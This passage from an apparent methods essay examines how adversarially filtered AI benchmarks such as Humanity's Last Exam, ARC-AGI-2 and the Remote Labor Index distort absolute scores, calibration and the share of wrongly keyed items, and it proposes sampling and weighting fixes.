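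The researchers then collected new judgments from 40 people for each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. In Recht's data, the new photographs had looked slightly clearer than the old. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

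Rankings held up much better than absolute scores. Taori and colleagues found that, for models trained in the standard way, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. Progress on ImageNet had carried over to new photographs, even though every model scored lower on them. One likely reason is that the selection used people's judgments of the photographs rather than any model's errors, so it didn't put any particular model at a disadvantage.

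### Tests that people pass and models fail

Some benchmark builders select items that people get right as well as items that models get wrong, which raises the human score and lowers the model's. Suppose people and a model each answer 80% of a pool correctly but find different items hard. Suppose also that two people's results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, as do the results of two attempts by the model. If a builder keeps only the items that one person passed and the model failed once, a new person would get 90% of them right, and the model would get 40% right on a fresh attempt. The benchmark would show people leading by 50 points, even though people and the model are equally accurate on the full pool.

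A builder who kept the items that the model passed and the person failed would find the model 50 points ahead. If people and the model found exactly the same items hard, neither selection would create a gap. The size of the gap therefore depends on how differently people and models fail and on which of them is better overall.

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet started in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It also tried to exclude puzzles that a computer could solve by brute-force search, which is a milder filter than keeping only puzzles that a leading model fails.

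A human score of 100% on such a test follows from the selection rule, which excludes puzzles that too few people solved. That score describes what a group can solve between them, while individual participants averaged about 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% soon after the launch, and by February 2026 Google had reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is above the participants' average but below the group score.

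The low early scores showed that the best models of the time couldn't solve many puzzles that people could. Searching for such puzzles is a reasonable way to show that they exist. But the scores can't show how far models were behind people at reasoning in general, because the puzzles weren't a representative sample of tasks that require reasoning.

Humans and models are also sometimes tested under different conditions. TruthfulQA's human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. The best GPT-3 model scored 58% without it. Internet access may explain some of that 36-point gap.

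### When removing easy items does little harm

Builders can make a test harder without singling out one model's failures. Suppose they remove only items that all the models in a comparison answered correctly, and these make up a share e of the test. A model's accuracy then changes from m to

(m − e) / (1 − e)

If a filter removes only items that every model answers correctly, it multiplies every gap between the models' scores by 1 / (1 − e), where e is the fraction of items removed, and their order can't change. For example, removing half of the items turns scores of 90% and 80% into 80% and 60%.

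Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*. They called an item easy if seven leading open models all answered it correctly and gave the right option a probability above 0.8, and they removed a random 90% of these items. They also thinned out groups of near-duplicates and removed items that all seven models could answer without seeing the question, which suggests that the answers had leaked into the training data.

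They applied the method to three multiple-choice tests and compared the scores of 29 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. (The ARC in the table is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.)

| Test | Items removed | Correlation with Arena ratings, before | After | After removing as many items at random |
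|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 68.9% | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 43.0% | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Agreement with human voters improved noticeably on ARC, barely on MMLU, and not on CommonsenseQA. With only 29 models, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the original ARC figure is about 0.58 to 0.89. The change in correlation is more certain than this interval suggests, because the before and after figures use the same models. The method also removed leaked and repeated items, so the improvement on ARC may not come from removing easy items.

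The rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.95 and 0.98 for the three tests. The better correlation on ARC therefore probably comes mostly from changes in the gaps between models' scores. In the paper's main comparison, the best model scored 93.9% on the full test and the weakest 73.8%, a gap of 20.1 points. After filtering, they scored 83.0% and 53.1%, a gap of 29.9 points. Near the top of a test, large differences in ability can appear as small differences in accuracy, and removing the easiest items spreads the scores out.

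This is good evidence that filtering for difficulty doesn't always ruin a ranking. When Phang and colleagues filtered heavily against one model at a time, their rankings became unstable and scores on two of their datasets ended up near chance. Gupta and colleagues called an item easy only if seven models from different developers agreed, and most of the models still scored far above chance after filtering.

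Even this kind of filtering lowers absolute scores. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.4% of the original ARC questions correctly and 81.9% of the filtered set. The first figure is the better estimate of how often it gets such science questions right.

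## How many of the surviving items are ambiguous or wrongly keyed?

A filter that keeps the items a model fails will keep even an easy item if its answer key is wrong, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. As the filter discards items the model can solve, wrongly keyed items make up a growing share of those that remain.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, 20 of which have wrong keys, and a model finds the true answer 90% of the time. It misses 98 of the 980 items with correct keys. It also fails all 20 items with wrong keys, assuming its mistakes never match those keys. The filter keeps these 118 items, and 17% of them have wrong keys, compared with 2% of the pool.

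If e is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is how often the model finds the true answer, then

share of wrong keys among kept items = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 2% of the items in the pool have wrong keys, filtering with a model that is right half the time leaves a benchmark with 4% wrong keys, and filtering with one that is right 99% of the time leaves 67%. Human checks help, but they have to catch most of the errors to undo the effect. If the model is right 90% of the time and reviewers remove half of the wrongly keyed items, 9% of the remaining items would still have wrong keys.

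Adversarial filtering removes some wrongly keyed items. If the model makes the same mistake as the question writer, its answer matches the wrong key, and the benchmark builder discards the item as too easy.

Wrong keys also make a model look overconfident, because the grader marks some of its confident correct answers wrong. Suppose the model in the example always states 90% confidence, and its 98 real misses were bad luck, so it has a 90% chance of getting each one right on a fresh attempt. If all the keys were correct, it would look perfectly calibrated on the filtered items. But it can't score on the 20 items with wrong keys, so its accuracy is 75% and it looks overconfident by 15 points. On the full pool, the same 20 items made it look overconfident by only 2 points.

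### Stronger filters keep more disputed items

Phang and colleagues filtered the same datasets with 18 different models and also measured how far people agreed on the items that survived each filter. Five crowd workers had labelled every item in the MNLI and SNLI evaluation sets, and the datasets' builders had accepted an item only if at least three of them agreed. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model it used. Among the surviving items, agreement fell almost steadily as the filtering model got stronger.

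This fits the arithmetic above, but low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving items were hard enough for careless people to get wrong, open to more than one reading, or simply mislabelled. They expect that filtering with several models at once wouldn't solve the problem, because they saw the same pattern with each model.

The pattern is milder for a recent language model, Gemini 3 Flash. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts labelled the sentiment of Reddit posts and disagreed about 63 of the 150 test posts. Gemini 3 Flash's label differed from the final consensus on 46% of the disputed posts and 26% of the others. If a benchmark kept only the 52 posts where the model differed from the consensus, 56% of them would be disputed, compared with 42% of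 the full test set.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Screening for Humanity's Last Exam passed 13,000 of 70,000 attempts. If the screening models never matched a wrong key, every wrongly keyed question would have passed, and wrong keys would have been about five times as common among the questions that passed as among all attempts. For example, an error rate of 3% would have risen to 16%.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to compare the answers with published research and concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

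The exam's builders replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, acknowledging that they hadn't expected reviewers to verify every solution in full. They offered rewards for reported errors after the release. Before the release, they had recruited students from leading US universities to solve two samples of 200 questions. The students, organisers and question authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the second sample, the builders estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

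The builders found a disagreement rate of about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions when several reviewers considered each one. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The builders argue that a single reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up, and some ask only for the most plausible of the options listed.

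These are good reasons to think the 25% includes some correct answers. But the lower figure comes from a process in which question writers could defend their own questions, and they had an incentive to because accepted questions could earn them co-authorship or a prize. Even the lower figure is high enough to matter when the leading models are only a few points apart.

The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), separately checked the question, answer and written solution for all 2,500 items.

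1. Outside experts judged each part. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key.
2. Internal experts considered this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.
3. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and models suggested others. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals, which produced 1,143 corrected questions.
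4. The researchers labelled the remaining 689 questions uncertain, because settling them would have required further expertise, outside sources or unstated assumptions.

Not all of the other 1,832 questions were wrong, since many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain questions are common in engineering and the humanities, where the researchers often couldn't establish whether an answer was right.

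The paper's accuracy figures allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

Some of those changes only fixed notation. Formatting errors were the most common fault in the wording of mathematics, chemistry and computer science questions. In the answers, the most common fault by far was that the answer was wrong, which accounted for 71% of answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. In one case, the answer key gave the wrong brain region for the damage that caused a patient's eye-movement paralysis.

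None of the audits shows how much of the error comes from filtering. To measure this, researchers would need to know how many of the rejected questions had wrong keys. Expert questions are hard to write and check, so the exam would probably have contained many errors even without filtering.

### Scores on the corrected exam

Zhai and colleagues tested the models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The table shows five of the models.

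| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, changed questions | Calibration error, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
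| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

The sum of accuracy and calibration error on the full set is almost the same before and after the corrections (78 and 79 for GPT-5.2). This suggests that the models' confidence hardly changed, and that their calibration improved because more of their confident answers matched the new keys.

The corrections removed between an eighth and a fifth of each model's calibration error. The effect could be larger if some of the 689 uncertain questions also have wrong keys. But faulty questions can't explain the very large calibration errors that models had when the exam came out. Even if GPT-4o had deserved full marks on every question that Zhai and colleagues later changed, its accuracy would have been about 29% and its calibration error above 60.

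The weaker models did much better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. After the corrections, Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of the changed questions right but 29% of all the questions. This is expected under the concentration argument, because an easy question can survive screening if its key is wrong. Another possible explanation is that the corrected keys favour answers that models tend to give, since models helped to find the suspect answers and propose new ones. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't rule it out.

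Errors in a question's wording, such as a contradiction or a missing condition, also seem to lower models' confidence. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such errors, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by between 2 and 11 points. A wrong answer key cannot have this effect, because the model sees only the question.

### Finding faulty items from models' answers

Checking every item by hand is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, propose a way to decide which ones experts should check first. They assume that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark measures about its ability. The probability that a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty z correctly is then

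P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Under this formula, better models are more likely to answer any given item correctly, so models that pass one item should tend to pass the others. If better models tend to fail an item that weaker ones pass, the item may be flawed.

The researchers collected the results of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks and calculated the average correlation between each item and the rest. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. This figure measures how well the method picks out faulty items, not how much of the benchmark is faulty.

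Many of the faults were in the grading. For one question about a price in GSM8K, a set of simple math problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". On a test that models have nearly mastered, such faults can determine the ranking. Truong and colleagues report that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

The method works only when some models pass an item and others fail it. If the key is wrong and every model fails, there is no correlation to calculate, and a strict filter keeps this kind of item. An item can also look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little new information. Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes a table of individual results on the exam by Phan and colleagues, but it covers only 19 models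 and has results for 39% of the possible model-question pairs.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Changing the key can't fix some items, because the mistake is to accept only one answer. One case in HLE-Verified is close to this. It involves a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question is how often the second accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory. But an engineer could defend the original answer as a description of what happens in practice, so a model could lose marks under either key for a reasonable reading of the question.

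ChaosNLI makes disagreement easier to study because it has 100 human labels for each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI. Suppose 60 people choose one label for an item and 40 choose another. A model that gives the majority label with 60% confidence matches that split exactly. But if the answer key contains only the majority label, the model is right on every such item and looks underconfident by 40 points. If a benchmark builder instead keeps the items on which a model chose the minority label, the benchmark marks as wrong an answer that 40 of the 100 people chose.

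Adjusting a model's confidence to match majority labels doesn't solve this. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that a calibration error of 10–12% remained after this adjustment in two older language models tested on ChaosNLI. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that researchers should identify ambiguous items before asking models to label them. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for disputed items and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of labels. Both proposals keep the items in the benchmark, but an item with a plainly wrong key should be corrected or removed.

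Training on adversarial data can also affect calibration. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, compared natural language inference models trained on adversarially collected items with models trained on ordinary ones (from SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI, according to their code documentation). Accuracy was about the same, but the model trained only on adversarial items was considerably more overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. Mixing in ordinary data reduced the overconfidence.

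Li and Michael point out that adversarial collection can distort the amount of ambiguity in either direction. Looking for items where a person and a model disagree tends to find ambiguous ones, but keeping only items that several people label the same way removes them. Adversarial NLI used both steps, and a model trained on the resulting data may see too few examples where being unsure is the right response.

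## Which tasks should a benchmark stand for?

Fixing the faulty items in a filtered benchmark doesn't make its items typical of what people ask. Critics of filtering usually want a random sample of ordinary tasks instead, but defenders can fairly ask which tasks count as ordinary. People use AI systems for so many purposes that there may be no single natural distribution of tasks to sample from.

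Psychologists ran into the same difficulty once they began to sample questions at random. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment in which Austrian students judged which of two US cities had more people. Ten students compared randomly drawn cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and ten others compared randomly drawn cities with more than 400,000.

| Cities sampled | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
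|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 inhabitants | 72.3% | 70.7% | −1.6 points |
| More than 400,000 inhabitants | 61.5% | 73.6% | 12.1 points |

Students recognised a larger share of the bigger cities and were more confident about them, but recognition was a poorer guide to size among those cities. When a student recognised only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one 77% of the time in the first population and 69% in the second. Ten students per group is a very small sample, but another 40 students, whose pairs the researchers had chosen to vary how often recognition helped, showed much the same difference. The 12 points also match what Dorst found for the 20 largest US cities.

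Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they don't know how to identify the right population. A random sample of one population is always a biased sample of some larger or smaller one. They suggest practical workarounds, such as choosing a small population and using all of it (every country in Africa, for example), or counting how often people come across each thing in daily life.

### Four populations for one chatbot

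Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 queries, of which 900 are routine and 100 are difficult. On the routine ones it states 85% confidence and gets 95% right, so it is underconfident by 10 points. On the difficult ones it states 80% confidence and gets 50% right, so it is overconfident by 30 points. If d is the share of difficult queries in a benchmark, then

overconfidence score = 30d − 10(1 − d) = 40d − 10

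| What the benchmark stands for | Share of difficult queries | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 10% | −6 points |
| One accountant's queries | 30% | 2 points |
| All queries, weighted by stakes | 50% | 10 points |
| Queries people couldn't answer themselves | 75% | 20 points |

The accountant's 30% is an assumption. The third row assumes that a mistake on a difficult query matters nine times as much as one on a routine query, so the 100 difficult queries count as much as the 900 routine ones. The fourth assumes that people could have handled 870 of the routine queries and 10 of the difficult ones themselves, which leaves 30 routine and 90 difficult.

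Whether this chatbot is overconfident depends on what it is used for. The first row is the relevant one for someone who wants help with emails. The last row matters more to people who have nobody else to ask, and they are also the least able to notice a wrong answer.

A filtered score is still not a good substitute. The chatbot gets 95 of the 1,000 queries wrong, 45 routine and 50 difficult. If it always gives the same answer to the same query, it would look overconfident by 82 points on a benchmark made of those 95. That is four times the highest figure in the table, and it doesn't describe any group of users, because people can't choose to ask only the queries the chatbot will get wrong. Users can ask only queries they can't answer themselves, but this lowers the chatbot's accuracy only to the extent that the same queries are hard for both.

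One real use of models resembles adversarial filtering. To save money, a company might send every query to a cheap model first and pass its apparent failures to a more expensive one. Those failures are the expensive model's natural task distribution, so a benchmark filtered against the cheap model would be a reasonable test of the expensive one.

### Reasons to look for failures

Hard items make it easier to detect that one model is better than another. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, compare an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both improvements remove a twentieth of the errors, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the second takes about 100 times as many items.

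This estimate is probably too high. The number of items needed to tell two models apart is roughly proportional to the share of items that only one of them gets right, divided by the square of the gap in their accuracy. Shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size would multiply the number by 100 if that share stayed the same, but two models that are both about 98% accurate can differ on no more than about 4% of items, so the true multiple is probably closer to ten. That would still turn a test of a few thousand items into one of tens of thousands. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten human labels each would cost more than $1 million.

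This is a reason to use difficult items, but builders can find those without looking at any model's answers. Rare failures are a better reason to use a model's answers to choose items. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 queries, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. People who search for such mistakes can find them much faster.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built Dynabench, a website where people write items to fool a current model and others check the results. In one project, trained analysts wrote text to fool a hate speech detector, and the developers retrained it after each round. Over four rounds, the detector made confirmed errors on 43.9% of 41,255 entries. The final detector scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models that HateCheck's creators had presented.

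Kiela and colleagues also argue that the average case is much less interesting than the worst case when a system does critical work with people. The argument is convincing for hate speech detection, where attacks are routine because people who want to post abuse will reword it until it gets through. It is weaker for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

Even for the detector, accuracy on a fixed collection of successful attacks doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need to fool it. Kiela and colleagues' preferred measure comes closer because it divides confirmed errors by all the items people wrote, including those the model got right. That rate still depends on who writes the items, and Kiela and colleagues expect expert linguists to fool the model more often than crowd workers do.

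They also accept that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data. Ideally, they would combine adversarial data with ordinary data, preferably from natural sources, to cover both the average and the worst case. They cite an experiment in which training only on adversarial questions made models worse at ordinary ones, while models trained on both kinds did well on both.

### Does failing a model make a test valid?

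Bowman and Dahl call examples that current models fail "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They worry that filtering removes examples that test skills the adversary model has already mastered. If the adversary handles negation well, for instance, few examples about negation will survive, and the benchmark won't reveal that a later model handles negation badly. Filtering also rewards models for being different from the adversary. A developer could avoid the adversary's training data so that its own model fails on different examples, which the benchmark wouldn't contain.

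They do see a place for adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark, to compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Their view on this is close to that of Kiela and colleagues.

However, Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to cover the full range of language skills that a task requires, and they don't think a sample of real queries is enough for that. People's beliefs about what a product can do limit what they ask it. Natural text can also test factual knowledge much more than language understanding. A researcher studying how well models handle negation may therefore need items that would be rare in a sample of real queries.

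Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, calls absolute scores on adversarially collected tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". As long as a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of a careful person, because reasonable people disagree about some items and a test could include only the items on which this person was in the minority. Bowman treats comparisons between models as a largely separate question.

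Some researchers had drawn the conclusions Bowman warns against. One paper cited the results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how people had collected the sentences. Kiela and colleagues similarly treat GPT-3's near-chance score on the same benchmark as evidence that models were still far from human performance.

"Meaningless" is a little too strong. If the builders publish how many items the adversary passed and failed, a later model's score shows how many of the failed items it can answer. But Bowman is right about scores reported on their own, which is how most readers see them.

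Bowman argues that understating what models can do is risky, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, even when they warn about real harms such as bias. Understating capabilities also leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to say which kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

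### Sampling paid work

A benchmark can also stand for paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test AI agents on freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. They chose the projects as follows.

1. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They excluded categories that require physical work, teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results people can't easily judge in a web browser. This left 43 categories by one count in the paper and 45 by another.
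2. They advertised in each remaining category and bought examples of past work from freelancers, for $41 each on average.
3. They added a smaller number of unusual projects from other sources.
4. They removed unsuitable projects and tidied up the rest, which left 240 projects in 23 categories.

Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

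When choosing projects for the RLI, the researchers first excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. They didn't screen individual projects in the other categories this way, so the RLI is much less filtered than Humanity's Last Exam. But when scores were low, the exclusion could still have mattered. If writing had made up 10% of the projects and agents had completed 60% of those successfully, the best score in October 2025 would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

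Mazeika and colleagues overstate their case when they call their projects a highly representative sample of remote knowledge work. They recruited by category, and they note that the jobs on Upwork lean more towards software than its list of categories does. Their best evidence is that the projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, about the same as a random sample of Upwork jobs.

Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Some of the rise up to July came from giving agents more resources. In 2025, an agent's work on a project cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5) and a second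 agent to criticise their work.

The July results also show that projects that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for models. The agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so keeping only the longest projects wouldn't have lowered their scores.

A test built from real tasks can still be unrealistic if it changes the conditions of the work. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a 1996 experiment in which many experienced construction executives bid too much in a laboratory auction. In their own industry, a bidder who had made a costly mistake could apparently get out of the contract by claiming an arithmetic error, but the experiment didn't allow this. Similarly, the RLI's original instructions barred agents from asking questions, although a freelancer can often check with the client.

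Other features make the projects easier than real work. The researchers made sure every brief was complete, and the index leaves out jobs that depend on dealing with clients or colleagues. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on the RLI and two similar benchmarks wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

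A benchmark's result depends heavily on the work it samples. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as close to human performance on one of those benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks are common to many professions and include writing, web research and administration. At about the same time, no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the RLI's projects. Both benchmarks use economically valuable work, but neither measures what AI can do for an average worker. Measuring that would require data on what workers use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes research that measures workers' adoption of generative AI with a nationally representative survey.

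### Questions from real users

AI companies are in the best position to sample what people ask, because they run the services. A random sample of one product's queries in a given month would represent how people used that product that month. The company would still have to decide whether to weight queries or users equally, since a few heavy users could dominate the sample. It would also need an answer key, and questions can be ambiguous even without adversarial filtering. Bowman and Dahl report that 36% of the short answers people gave for Natural Questions, a dataset of naturally occurring questions, differed significantly from the majority answer.

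Starting with real questions isn't enough if they are then filtered for difficulty, as they were for FACTS Parametric. A test made from conversations that users flagged as wrong has the same problem, because the users do the filtering and the model they were talking to is the adversary. Suppose an old model and a new one are both right on 90% of queries, and the correlation between their correctness is 0.4. If users flag a random selection of the old model's errors, the new model will get 0.9 × (1 − 0.4), or 54%, of the flagged queries right. It will appear to have fixed more than half of the old model's errors, although it makes just as many overall.

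Users also can't flag mistakes they don't notice. Someone who asks how to word an invitation can see when the result is poor, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug may believe a confident wrong answer. A flagged set therefore probably contains too few errors on questions that people couldn't answer themselves.

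## How can a hard benchmark also describe ordinary performance?

Benchmark builders can publish hard items and still show how models do on ordinary ones, but only if they keep some of the information that filtering usually discards.

### Keep a random sample of the rejected items

Suppose a builder has 10,000 items, and the adversary model fails 1,000 of them. The builder publishes all 1,000, plus 100 drawn at random from the 9,000 the adversary answered correctly. A new model then answers both sets.

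| Adversary's result | Items in pool | Items tested | New model's accuracy | Mean confidence | Weight per tested item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 85% | 1 |
| Passed | 9,000 | 100 | 99% | 97% | 90 |

An item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection. Each failed item was certain to be in the test, so it counts once. Each of the others had a 1 in 90 chance, so it stands for 90 items. The weighted results estimate how the model would do on the whole pool:

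accuracy = (1 × 400 + 90 × 99) / 10,000 = 93.1%

mean confidence = (1 × 850 + 90 × 97) / 10,000 = 95.8%

The model is overconfident by 2.7 points across the whole pool, compared with 45 points on the failed items alone. Without the weights, the 1,100 results would give an estimate of 41 points, so adding easy items helps little unless they are weighted by their share of the pool.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The weights depend only on how the builder chose the items, so they work for any model, including one released years later. Search engine researchers use the same method. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) notes that the method is safe to use on new systems that played no part in building the test collection.

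Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 easier items. Their accuracy has a standard error of √(0.99 × 0.01 / 100), or about 1 point. They represent nine tenths of the pool, so the pool accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The overconfidence score has the same standard error if the model states 97% on all 100. But these estimates are based on only one mistake. An exact 95% interval for the error rate on the easier items runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, which puts the overconfidence on the pool between 1.8 and 6.7 points.

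Testing about 390 failed items and 710 others could reduce the standard error to 0.4 points without increasing the total number of tests. This split follows Neyman allocation, which tests each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Nobody knows those standard deviations in advance, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from how consistently a smaller model answers each question in ten attempts. On average, this method needed 23% fewer labelled items than plain random sampling for the same precision.

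A builder can also give every item its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that testing a model on the items it is least sure of will probably overstate its errors, especially if it is overconfident. They correct for this by weighting each item according to its known chance of selection. However, Liu and colleagues found that individual weights did no better than random sampling in their tests. Using a few large groups is safer, because with individual weights a single error on an item that was very unlikely to be selected can dominate the estimate.

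None of these methods works if the builder tests no rejected items, because those items then have zero chance of selection and 1 divided by zero isn't a usable weight. Suppose two models give identical answers to the 1,000 failed items, getting 400 right, but the first gets all of the remaining 9,000 right and the second gets them all wrong. Any weighting of the 1,000 results gives both models the same estimate, although their true accuracies are 94% and 4%.

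A builder who counted the rejected items can at least report those limits. The limits are unknown if question writers deleted every draft that a model answered correctly and didn't record how many they deleted. For Humanity's Last Exam, a random sample of 300 of the roughly 57,000 rejected attempts would be enough to estimate a model's accuracy on all 70,000 with a standard error below 2.4 percentage points, provided the organisers kept the questions and the answers are sound.

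Weighting recovers performance on the pool, but the pool may still differ from the tasks people give a model. The comparison sentences that Burkert and colleagues used for M-GATE have the same limitation.

### Screen with several models and score others

Many readers will still look only at the score on the hard items. Builders can make that score fairer by changing how they screen.

The easiest improvement is to score a model on fresh attempts instead of the ones used to select the items. This removes the bias from selecting items the model failed by chance, but not from selecting items it fails consistently.

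Builders can also screen with several models and leave those models out of the comparison. Suppose every model answers 80% of a pool correctly. All models fail the same tenth of the items, and each fails one in nine of the rest, independently of the others. The table shows the results for a model that was not used in the screening and always states 80% confidence.

| The builder keeps an item if | Share of pool kept | Outside model's accuracy | Overconfidence score |
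|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen model fails it | 20% | 44% | 36 points |
| At least one of three models fails it | 37% | 65% | 15 points |
| All three models fail it | 10% | 1% | 79 points |

Under each rule, all outside models have the same expected score, which is fair because they are equally good. A screening model that always repeats its answers would score 0% under the first and third rules and 46% under the second. Leaving out the screening models therefore removes an unfair comparison.

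Keeping only items that three models all fail is fairer to any one model than keeping items that a single model fails. But it leaves mostly items that every model gets wrong, including those with wrong answer keys, so the scores still aren't typical of the pool. Using more adversaries can therefore improve a ranking while making the absolute scores and measured calibration more misleading.

The evaluation may also need to exclude models related to the screening models, since Phang and colleagues found that the penalty carries over to models built on the same pretrained model. Rebuilding part of the benchmark with different models is one way to check for such effects. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to construct tests of code security, did this for 40 scenarios. The rankings on the two versions correlated above 0.9, and neither version systematically favoured the models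 that had built it. Constructing tests differs from screening items by whether models fail them, but the same check would work for a filtered benchmark.

Comparing the filtering models' scores with those of other models is less informative. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used models from five families for filtering. Claude and GPT models scored higher than the comparison group, while the eight other models from the filtering families averaged slightly lower, at 5.96 compared with 6.17. The paper attributes the high scores to better safety training. This may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from real differences between the models.

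*ArenaBencher* (2025) revises items using the failures of a random group of models, and rates a benchmark as fairer when failures are spread evenly across all the models. This rating helps detect a benchmark aimed at one model, but it also penalises a sound benchmark on which weak models fail more often than strong ones.

### Estimate difficulty and ability together

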